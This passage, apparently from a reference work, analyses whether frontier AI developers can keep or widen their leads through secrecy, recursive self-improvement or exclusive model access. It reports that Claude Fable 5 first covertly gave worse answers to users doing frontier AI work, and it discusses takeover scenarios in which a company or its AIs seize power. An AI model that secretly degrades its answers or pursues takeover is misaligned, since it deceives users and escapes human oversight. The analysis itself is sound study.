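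Whether Ding meant to help the Chinese government matters a lot in court but little to the question of leaks, since a private startup can also compete with Google. The convictions show what he took but don't establish whether a rival gained anything from it. Much of the material described how to build and run Google's computing systems, so anyone using it would also have needed a lot of hardware.

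Anthropic has exposed some of its own secrets by accident. In March 2026 it made nearly 3,000 files public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. Days later it published the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. The code ran to about 500,000 lines (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). People had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic took it down, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic had exposed an early version of the tool's code in a similar way in February 2025.

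The leaked code was for Claude Code's harness, the software that connects the model to other tools and sets limits on its behavior. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so a competitor could study the code to improve its own coding agent. The leak didn't include Claude's weights. American and Chinese competitors could download the code, though an American company that copied it directly would have been more likely to be sued than a Chinese one.

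In April, a few people in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The forum members could use the model, but there was no report that they had copied its weights. A distiller with the same access could have collected answers from a model that the public couldn't use.

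### Security since 2024

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the leading American developers were hardly better protected than ordinary startups. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, at the time rated its own security at level 0 on its scale of 0 to 4. He predicted that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The investor Marc Andreessen assumed that China was already downloading all of the American developers' research and code every night.

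The distillation campaigns are a reason to doubt Andreessen. If Alibaba already had Claude's weights, it would hardly have needed the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic says it collected. But Chinese spies might have files they don't share with companies, or might have taken code but no weights. Aschenbrenner's prediction is harder to check, because a successful theft may never become public and followers can catch up quickly without stealing anything.

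There is little evidence on how secure developers are today. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but they had consulted experts, not inspected the companies. After the Claude Code leak, which exposed half a million lines of code, Anthropic said it was introducing measures to prevent another and denied that anyone had bypassed its normal release safeguards. If that is true, those safeguards were not enough to prevent the leak.

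Aschenbrenner thought developers could protect their secrets. He guessed that only dozens of people at a company need to know exactly how to implement a given breakthrough, and he pointed to trading firms that stay ahead even though an employee could reveal their methods in an hour's conversation. But an AI developer, unlike a trading firm, sells a product that shows competitors what is possible, so it can't keep everything secret even if its staff say nothing.

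### What atomic spies obtained

The Soviet atomic bomb project shows how much stolen methods can help a rival that still has to do the expensive work itself. Spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American project, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Fuchs and Ted Hall, a physicist who volunteered to spy at 19, described ways to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Others supplied plans of the Oak Ridge plant and data on a Canadian reactor. Two different spies supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet leaders that it wasn't an American trick.

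The Soviet Union still didn't test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. Most of the effort in the American project had gone into making such material, and the Soviet Union couldn't get it from documents. The United States and its allies had also tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore.

The stolen design helped the Soviet Union get around that shortage because it used plutonium, which the country could make from its low-grade ore. Separating enough uranium for a simpler type of bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The leak therefore weakened controls on materials, and a leaked training method that saves computing power could weaken American controls on chips in the same way.

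*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb within a few years without spies, and that spying saved it a slight but possibly important amount of time. Some of that saving came from the official account of the American bomb project, which the United States published in August 1945 and Soviet engineers used as a general guide.

This history is a better guide to stolen methods than to stolen weights. A thief who steals methods still needs chips to train a model, just as the Soviet Union still needed plutonium to build a bomb. But weights already contain the result of the expensive training run, so a thief who steals them needs chips only to run the model. The Soviet Union's four-year delay is no reason to expect a similar delay after a theft of weights, which Aschenbrenner compared to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb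 made at Los Alamos.

### What secrecy costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their levels with an imaginary researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's training recipe depends on that data. Without compartments, she gets the whole recipe in a chat message. At level 2, her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two people write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and someone carries it to her compartment on a storage device.

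She would presumably have to repeat all that to ask a follow-up question. Such delays could do a lot of damage in AI research, where the right data often depends on the rest of the recipe. Compartments also restrict the personal contact through which staff pick up tacit knowledge, so they may keep new colleagues as well as spies from learning how to rescue a failing training run.

Hiring gets harder as well. At level 4, the company reviews what staff publish and requires them to report certain relationships. At level 5, it might also limit its most sensitive work to citizens of one country and require some staff to live on site. Researchers who dislike this can move to a less restrictive competitor and take what they know with them. The American bomb project needed talent so badly that it couldn't be selective in hiring, which made spies harder to keep out.

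Secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can find a developer's mistakes. When Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's public assessment, other researchers lost the chance to check METR's reasoning. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy could increase the risks from AI by making systems more opaque, and that security measures could backfire if they drive scientists out of conscientious projects.

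Whether a company gains from tighter security depends partly on how much was leaking before. Suppose a developer makes 100 improvements a year and 40 of them leak to a Chinese rival, leaving 60 that only the developer has. New security measures halve the share that leaks but slow research by 10%. The developer now makes 90 improvements, of which 18 leak, so it keeps 72 to itself. If only 10 had leaked before the measures, they would reduce the number it keeps from 90 to about 86. The developer comes out ahead only if more than about 18% of its improvements were leaking before.

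Tighter security would slow the developer by 10% without any gain against an American competitor that had learned nothing from the leaks. Aschenbrenner used the same 10% figure to explain why companies underinvest in security, since each fears falling behind the others. He thought they should accept the slowdown together, because the United States would be better off keeping 90% of its pace than having everything stolen. That comparison assumes everything would otherwise be stolen. If few methods were reaching China, slowing every American developer by 10% would shrink the American lead.

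## Does a lead grow or shrink when research speeds up?

If AI made everyone's research five times as fast, a rival could do a year's worth of catch-up work in about ten weeks. But the leader would also make discoveries five times as fast during those weeks. Whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on who speeds up, how fast secrets leak, and whether one measures the lead in months or in ideas.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

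*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses a simple model to argue that one project could get far ahead of the rest even if many were making fast progress. In the model, several projects find new ideas, each at its own rate. A project that finds an idea can share it with everyone or hoard it. Each project can use all the shared ideas plus its own hoard. The leader has the largest hoard and finds ideas slightly faster than the second-best project, so the gap between them grows. The gap grows faster if having more ideas helps a project find new ones. The leader doesn't have to discover more than all its rivals combined to pull further ahead, because the rivals don't pool their hoards.

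Hoarding only works if the ideas stay secret. Kokotajlo assumed that progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thought leaks and successful spying would increase only a little, because people would still work in ordinary companies and use much the same internet. He wasn't very confident about this, since new AI tools could make spying either easier or harder. He also thought a leading company could go years without selling its discoveries. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit, and by his account it was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

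England's early industrial history posed a difficulty for Kokotajlo's argument. England tried to keep its technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs officers. Kokotajlo answered that a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project.

He later found a different mistake, which he said none of his critics had caught. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had shown the leader's hoard of ideas would grow, and had assumed from this that the leader's lead in years would last. A hoard of 100 ideas is a two-year lead if the follower gains 50 ideas a year, but a lead of only about ten weeks if the follower gains 500 a year. To stay two years ahead at the faster pace, the leader would need a hoard of 1,000 ideas.

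He compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp. If one entered three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas private, the leader's lead grows in ideas but stays the same in time. Now suppose the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public sources, which also speed up its competitors. Its lead then grows slightly in ideas but shrinks dramatically in time.

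One commenter asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky." Another commenter pointed out that leaking and spying are largely social, so they might not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would be enough to offset the shrinkage.

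### Adding a leak rate

A small extension of the model can help with that last point. It is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose the leader finds *a* ideas a year and hoards them all, while the follower finds *b*. G is the number of ideas by which the leader is ahead. The hoarded ideas leak to the follower at a rate of L a year. If L is 2, an idea stays secret for half a year on average. Then:

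change in G per year = a − b − L × G

When the gap is small, there is little to leak, so the gap grows. As it grows, more ideas leak each week, until the leaks cancel out the leader's faster research. The gap then settles at:

G = (a − b) / L

From then on the follower gains *b* ideas a year from its own work and *a* − *b* from leaks, which is *a* in total. It is moving as fast as the leader. Dividing the gap by that speed gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position:

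clock-time lead = (1 − b/a) / L

| Case | a | b | L | Gap in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 years (5 weeks) |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 200 | 80 | 2 | 60 | 0.3 years (16 weeks) |
| The leader and the leaks double | 200 | 80 | 4 | 30 | 0.15 years (8 weeks) |
| Both developers double | 200 | 160 | 2 | 20 | 0.1 years (5 weeks) |
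| Both developers and the leaks double | 200 | 160 | 4 | 10 | 0.05 years (under 3 weeks) |

A leader that speeds up alone eventually triples its lead, measured in time. With L at 2, the gap grows from 10 ideas to about 42 in the first six months, then slowly approaches 60.

In this model, if both developers' research doubles in speed but leaks don't speed up, the lead in time ends up where it started. At first it falls by about half, because the follower can get through the same 10 ideas twice as fast. Kokotajlo had overlooked this shrinkage. The lead then recovers because the slow leaks let the leader build up a larger hoard of ideas. If leaks speed up as well, the lead stays at half its old length.

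The lead in time never exceeds 1/L (six months when L is 2), no matter how fast the leader becomes. Even a follower that discovered nothing would get each of the leader's ideas after an average of six months.

Nobody has measured L for AI developers, but it is probably higher between American companies than between the United States and China. American rivals also have more chips than Chinese ones, so they find more ideas themselves. Suppose the leader finds 100 ideas a year, an American rival finds 90 with L at 4, and a Chinese rival finds 40 with L at 1. The leader is nine days ahead of the American rival and about seven months ahead of the Chinese one. If the leader alone doubles its speed, its lead over the American rival grows more than fivefold, to about 50 days. Its lead over the Chinese rival grows by only a third, to nearly ten months, because it was already more than half of its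 one-year maximum. In relative terms, a private speedup would therefore change the gaps between American companies much more than the gap with China.

Published research, like the wind in Kokotajlo's example, shortens the lead in time by speeding up both developers equally. If outsiders also published 900 ideas a year that both developers could use, the gap at the table's starting point would still be 10 ideas, but each developer would gain 1,000 ideas a year, so the lead would be 0.01 years, or less than four days. This effect has probably weakened since 2019, because leading American developers publish less.

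The model gives all ideas equal value and leaves out leaks from the follower to the leader. It also leaves out compute, so the 1/L limit applies to ideas and not to capability.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes two ways a gap can widen even if AI doesn't improve AI: a company that deploys its models widely collects data to learn from, and its profits pay for infrastructure. Leaked methods do little to close such a gap. The last big omission from the model is growth that feeds on itself, since the model keeps *a* and *b* constant however many ideas the developers have.

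### A fixed delay in faster growth

Suppose a follower's capability always equals the leader's from three months earlier. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower (2^(3/6)). If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable (2^3).

Growth could also speed up continuously. In some economic models, capability approaches infinity at a fixed date. In the simplest case, capability is proportional to one divided by the time left. Twelve months before that date, the leader is at 1/12. The follower, three months behind, is at the leader's earlier level of 1/15, so the ratio between them is 1.25. One month before the date, the leader is at 1 and the follower is at 1/4, so the ratio is 4.

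| How capability grows | Leader's advantage with a three-month delay |
|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 1.09 times |
| Doubles every six months | 1.4 times |
| Doubles every month | 8 times |
| Toward a limit date, 12 months before it | 1.25 times |
| Toward a limit date, one month before it | 4 times |

Real capability can't become infinite, so growth would hit a ceiling before the limit date. The follower would reach that ceiling three months after the leader. An eightfold advantage might therefore last only a few months, and whether it matters depends on what the leader could do with it in that time.

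A three-month delay may not stay at three months. The part spent on research should shrink as AI speeds up the follower's research, but better AI won't by itself shorten the waits for training runs and new chips. As progress speeds up, those waits could make up most of the remaining lead.

### Is growth feeding on itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for the conditions under which AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no increase in researchers or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to be greater than one:

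return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is low if ideas quickly become harder to find. The other two are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If the three quantities were 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7, their product would be 0.67. AI would still be helping to improve AI, but progress would slow unless the developer added people or chips.

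Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimate that the product exceeds one if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Progress can still accelerate because developers keep buying chips and hiring people.

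Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's co-authors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure is therefore only weakly reassuring. It also relies on engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work, and such estimates have been badly wrong before.

If the product stays below one, each doubling takes longer than the last, so a three-month lead amounts to a smaller and smaller difference in capability. The leader also has to work on the hardest remaining problems while the follower still has easier ones to solve.

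The acceleration could also come in spurts. AI is probably best at improving the parts of model training where it can easily check the result, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code uses half of the chips' capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. If the leader reaches that limit in January and the follower reaches it in April, the leader's advantage doubles for three months and then goes back to what it was. The parts that AI can't improve also limit the gains. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, making one free only halves the total.

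Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. He still sees two or three developers consolidating into an oligopoly that has the best models and the resources to build the next ones. A few companies could therefore stay ahead even without a fast takeoff.

### Estimates of an explosion

The 9% figure describes AI that assists human researchers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines what would happen after AI could do all of the work. It holds the supply of chips constant and assumes that a developer could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown.

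The efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months, and the cost of running them halved about every four. Neither figure measures software progress perfectly, because the first leaves out improvements made after the main training and the second includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought chose a value between the two, a doubling time of about six months. Software probably improved faster than research effort grew, which suggests that AIs doing research could improve themselves faster than ideas become harder to find.

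The two major obstacles to an intelligence explosion are the fixed supply of chips, which limits the number of experiments, and the time needed to train each new model, which can be months. Forethought thinks both will slow progress but may not stop the explosion, because better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built on this work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guessed that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, which include gains from more compute, but the explosion would have to produce that much progress through software alone.

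The estimates also assume that AI can do all of the research. They depend on how much faster research becomes when it is first automated, how quickly ideas become harder to find, and how far software can improve. None of these is known with any precision, so the percentages are informed guesses. If chips keep getting more plentiful during the explosion, progress would be faster than estimated.

At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three years of progress would be 42 points. If that progress were spread evenly over one year, a one-month lag between American companies would grow from about 1 point to 3.5, and a Chinese developer's six-month lag would grow from 7 points to 21. With ten years of progress in one, those gaps would be about 12 and 70 points.

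These figures assume the follower goes through the same explosion a little later. If it kept the old pace of 14 points a year, it would need three years to make up the 42 points. The follower would be much better off if it could use the leader's model for its own research.

### Building on the leader's own model

Dario Amodei has argued that AI that improves itself could lock in the American lead over China. Parker Whitfill has objected to this kind of argument. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells GPT-8. A fast follower could use GPT-8 to build a GPT-9. It would then be ahead of OpenAI while having spent far less, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

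Instead of distilling GPT-8, the follower uses it to write code, plan experiments and look for better methods. The resulting model could be better than GPT-8.

A developer that trails the leader could gain a lot from using the leader's model. If each point on the index makes AI research 9% more productive, a developer whose own best model is 8 points behind would be about half as productive as the leader, and using the leader's model would remove that disadvantage. This is a rough estimate, because the 9% figure describes improvement over time, not differences between companies.

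The objection is weaker as an argument that the follower would overtake the leader. OpenAI would have had GPT-8 for longer. If it used the model internally for four months before selling it, it would be four months into work on GPT-9 when the follower started. OpenAI would also have its own code, records of failed experiments and probably more chips. But Whitfill's example does show that a leader's head start from earlier rounds needn't accumulate, because each release gives followers a new starting point.

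A leader can avoid this by not releasing its best model. It could sell a weaker model, a model that is good at only a few things, or just the products its AI makes. It could also release its best model but limit how much outsiders can use it. Such limits might be enough to stop a rival if automated research requires running thousands of copies at once. Or it could sell the model but forbid customers to use it for AI research. Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown that this was legally or technically possible.

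In June 2026, Anthropic tried to stop the developers most willing to break its existing ban on using Claude to build competing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Fable has classifiers, programs that sort users' requests, to detect work on frontier language models. This work includes systems for training a model across many chips, pipelines for the first stage of training, and AI chip design. Anthropic gave safety as its reason, saying it didn't want to help others build equally risky systems that might lack comparable safeguards.

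In the first version, Fable deliberately gave such users worse answers without telling them. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologized the next day and decided to make the limits visible. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 now answers the request and the user sees a notice. In the API, the request fails by default and returns a reason.

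Goldman adds that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The limits could still matter, because very few of Claude's users are building frontier models. An estimate of how much the limits slowed those users would be more useful, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

The effect on other leading American developers is probably small, because OpenAI and Google have their own models that are nearly as good. Chinese developers have more to lose, and Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, reports that experts expected the restrictions to make their work harder. But they could still ask Fable for help with ordinary programming, which is a large part of AI research and which the classifiers are supposed to allow. They could also use a competing American model. One company's ban can't keep much from a follower unless the other leaders have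 similar bans or clearly worse models.

Critics complained about who could still use the model. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic let itself use Fable for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its advantage. Willison (2026) reproduces Howard's alternative, in which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard was making a point about consistency, since he doesn't want to slow AI research at all.

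The frontier could still advance under this rule, although he said that "by definition" it wouldn't. A company in second place could use the leader's model to take the lead. It would then have to stop using its own model, and the old leader could start using it. The gaps would probably become very small, but the companies could keep overtaking one another.

Faster research gives a leader more reason to keep its best model to itself. Suppose it uses each new model internally for four months before selling it. By the time followers get that model, the leader's newest one is about 1.6 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. The larger lead might then be worth the lost sales, provided the company had enough money to keep paying for chips. A company that depended on revenue from its newest model might have to release it anyway,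 and its investors might not support it for as long as DeepMind's parent company supported DeepMind.

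## Could a private lead become a decisive advantage?

A developer that stays three months ahead of its rivals can sell a better product. It would need much more than that to dominate the world:

1. It gets ahead.
2. It stays ahead, because its gains don't leak and rivals don't find them independently.
3. Its lead grows into a large difference in capability.
4. It turns that capability into economic, political or military power.
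5. Nobody stops it.

Someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all of them would happen about a third of the time. At 50% each, they would all happen about 3% of the time.

### A company that improves its own tools

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a small group could carry out such a plan. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

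Hanson imagined a venture capitalist reviewing the business plan of UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to spend millions of dollars improving them, use the improved tools to make still better ones, and keep the main improvements to itself, though it might sell a few minor patents. Once its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries, it plans to expand suddenly and basically "take over the world."

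Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart described how computers could help people think, including the people who build computers. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead on a technology that later changed the economy, and it was using its own tools to build better ones. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

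He also listed factors that make the winner of a competition much better than everyone else. The first two columns below give some of these factors, and the other two give rough judgments of how they apply to AI developers today.

| Hanson's factor | Effect on the winner's margin | Among leading American developers | Between American and Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Widens it | All have enormous computing power | Chinese developers have far fewer chips |
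| Earlier wins help with later ones | Widens it | Each uses its own strong models for research | Chinese developers have weaker models to use |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it | The biggest known choice, the transformer, is public | The same |
| Information leaks | Narrow it | Staff change employers often | Distillation and published papers matter more |
| Shared standards | Narrow it | Similar model designs make a borrowed idea easy to use | Similar designs, but fewer chips to run them on |
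| Legal barriers to sharing | Can widen it | Trade-secret law does little about what people remember | Export rules restrict chips |

Shared standards matter because a competitor can make more use of a leak if it builds things in the same way. Hanson thought farming and industry produced less dominant winners than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all the others, mainly because information leaked more easily, helped by shared standards. Judging by his factors, a country is more likely to pull far ahead of other countries than an American company is to pull far ahead of its domestic rivals.

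### Output that feeds back into the competitor

Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or changes the competitor itself. He thought Engelbart's tools had very little of it. A word processor saves a writer from retyping a page but doesn't supply ideas. If Engelbart overestimated the importance of typing by a factor of ten, an expected 20% improvement would have been 2%.

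Yudkowsky borrowed the number k from nuclear physics to describe how much further improvement each improvement leads to. In a reactor, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off, and the chain reaction dies out if k is below one. Suppose better tools make a team 50% more productive, the team uses that gain to become another 10% more productive, and the next round adds only 1%. The team ends up at 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01, or about 1.7 times its original productivity. That wouldn't let it progress faster than an outside world with a thousand times as many people.

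A company also gains little from faster research if it gets most of its progress from elsewhere:

gain in overall pace = share of progress made in-house × gain in the speed of in-house research

If a company produces 1% of the research progress it uses, making its own research 50% faster speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. If it produces 60%, the speedup is 30%. No one has measured this share for a frontier developer, and it has probably risen as developers have published less. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage.

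Frontier developers use what they build to improve their own work far more than Engelbart's team did, since their models write much of the code for the next models. But Cunningham and colleagues estimated that better AI doesn't yet raise research productivity enough to sustain an acceleration, which in Yudkowsky's terms means k is probably still below one.

Yudkowsky had another reason to expect one AI to pull ahead. AI systems in 2008 had such different designs that they could hardly share what they had learned, so he expected each system's improvements to stay within it. This argument is much weaker now because most leading language models are transformers, and a training trick that works for one will often work for another. A rival can also train on a model's answers without knowing its design. Developers that want to stop rivals from using their improvements therefore have to keep them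 secret.

### How long a lead would be enough?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom found that leading technology projects had typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. He thought such a lead might be enough for a decisive advantage if AI improved very quickly, even if the second project began its own rapid improvement before the first had finished.

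Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from using it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body powerful enough to solve all major global coordination problems. A cautious or decent group might choose not to use the advantage. Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely to use it than a group of people would.

Kokotajlo tried to estimate how long a lead would have to be to become decisive. He observed that the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. He concluded that, at several times since the Industrial Revolution, a great power with a 30-year lead over everyone else could have conquered the world. If technology changes 10 to 100 times faster in future, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would give the same advantage.

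| Pace of change compared with the Industrial Revolution | Lead equivalent to 30 years |
|---|---|
| The same | 30 years |
| 10 times as fast | 3 years |
| 60 times as fast | 6 months |
| 100 times as fast | Under 4 months |

By this rule, a six-month American lead over China would be decisive only if technology in general, including weapons, factories and power stations, changed about 60 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, which is far short of that.

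Kokotajlo originally gave at least a 30% chance that a takeoff at this speed would put a single project in such a position. He later withdrew his argument that the leader would keep its lead as measured in time, and came to think that widely shared progress makes a decisive advantage much less likely. He still stood by the threshold of 0.3 to 3 years.

The threshold is also open to doubt. Kokotajlo's examples are great powers that already had armies and industries, while an AI company starts with neither. The German army of 1939 might also have run out of fuel in the world of 1910. Better weapons don't guarantee control of a country either. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 with equipment decades ahead of the Taliban's, and the Taliban were back in power 20 years later.

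### Do followers catch up as returns diminish?

A follower doesn't have to match the leader if the leader's extra capability is worth little. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* develops this idea by comparing a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a developer whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper chips and from better methods that everyone shares. They end up equal on a given measure if the difference between them shrinks to nothing over time:

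P(bᵗ × C) − P(aᵗ × C) → 0

P is performance on that measure, C is the computing power both start with, and t is time in years. The frontier developer's effective computing power grows by a factor of b each year and the other developer's by a smaller factor, a. The difference always vanishes if the measure has a maximum, as a test scored out of 100 does. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a supercomputer.

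If the measure has no maximum, the difference between two models often remains or grows, so the same two models can seem to converge on one measure and diverge on another. Under a common rule for how models improve, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose the leader always has 90 times the follower's compute, so it makes half as many mistakes per step, and that any mistake ruins the task.

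| Errors per step, leader and follower | Difference in accuracy per step | Longest task each completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 10 percentage points | 7 steps and 3 steps |
| 1% and 2% | 1 percentage point | 69 steps and 34 steps |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 693 steps and 346 steps |

The follower has almost matched the leader's accuracy by the last row, but the gap between the longest tasks they can complete has grown from four steps to 347.

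For some dangerous uses of AI, a model that reliably completes the job is good enough, and further improvement adds little. Once cheap models reach that level, the leader loses its monopoly. In war, however, the result depends on being better than the opponent, and a small edge can decide it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* acknowledges that its mathematics doesn't cover contests where only rank matters. Those contests may matter most for world domination.

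The argument also assumes that better methods reach everyone, so convergence would be slower if leading companies kept theirs private. Even if everyone shared their methods, the gap on measures with a maximum score would first grow and then shrink. Convergence could therefore take a long time, while a leader might need its advantage for only a few months.

### From capability to power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the opposing view for Grace's guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or alliance in wartime. A small group with better technology still tends to do research more slowly than everyone else combined. It also has a good reason to sell the technology, which is worth more when more people use it.

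Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce only $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of the world economy. A developer with a larger budget would need a smaller gain, but even one that spent $50 billion a year would have to become 200 times as productive to reach the same $10 trillion.

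A commenter objected that a group doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting, which also takes people and expensive equipment. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the reverse.

Grace also argued that all the copies of a model together might be more capable than the rest of humanity, yet have no strategic advantage, because thousands of customers are using them for different purposes. A developer that sells its model gives up some control over how it is used in return for revenue, and could keep more control by holding its best model back.

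In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano accepted that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He added that this would tend to take less and less time if progress accelerated. He didn't think the same was plausible for a company.

Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that took over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, and perhaps some trickery, rather than through war. He usually also assumed that the company's own AIs had already taken over the company.

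Commenters on Grace's guide discussed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men under Cortés, and later under Pizarro, overthrew empires of millions. Others pointed out that the Spanish had help from disease and from large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have human allies too. The example shows that a small force can win by exploiting other people's conflicts. But the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Spaniards before, whereas governments already watch AI companies closely.

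### What exclusive access gave selected companies

Project Glasswing offers some evidence of how much a better model is worth to the companies that have it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for security flaws in their own and open-source software. Chinese and Russian companies were barred from using it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 companies that had access with 267 Chinese technology companies over the six months before and the six months after the launch.

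The study compares the rise in disclosures at companies with access to the rise at companies without it. Access raised disclosures to about 2.2 times what they would otherwise have been (e^0.784, from a difference of 0.784 on a logarithmic scale), or about 36 extra flaws per company per month, compared with an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their expected level. The companies' own security teams went from publishing about 4 flaws a month to 32, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

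Anthropic chose large and important companies, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Mosk also compared the 13 companies with 26 large non-Chinese ones and found a rise of only about 40%. But that comparison ends in May, after two months of access, and the effect measured against Chinese companies was also smaller in those months.

The evidence about attackers is weaker. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese companies, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to other large non-Chinese companies. If companies disclose twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share falls by half.

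The study shows that a better model can give its users a substantial practical advantage within months. It doesn't show that the advantage compounds, because finding more flaws in its routers doesn't help Cisco build a better AI model. The period of exclusive access was also short, as Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access on June 2, eight weeks after the launch.

Mythos Preview's lead was larger over Chinese rivals than over American ones. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, it scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. A developer that kept such a model to itself could search everyone's software for vulnerabilities without disclosing them. That would be closer to a strategic advantage, but a study of companies repairing their own products can't show how much power it would give the developer.

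### Market dominance and world domination

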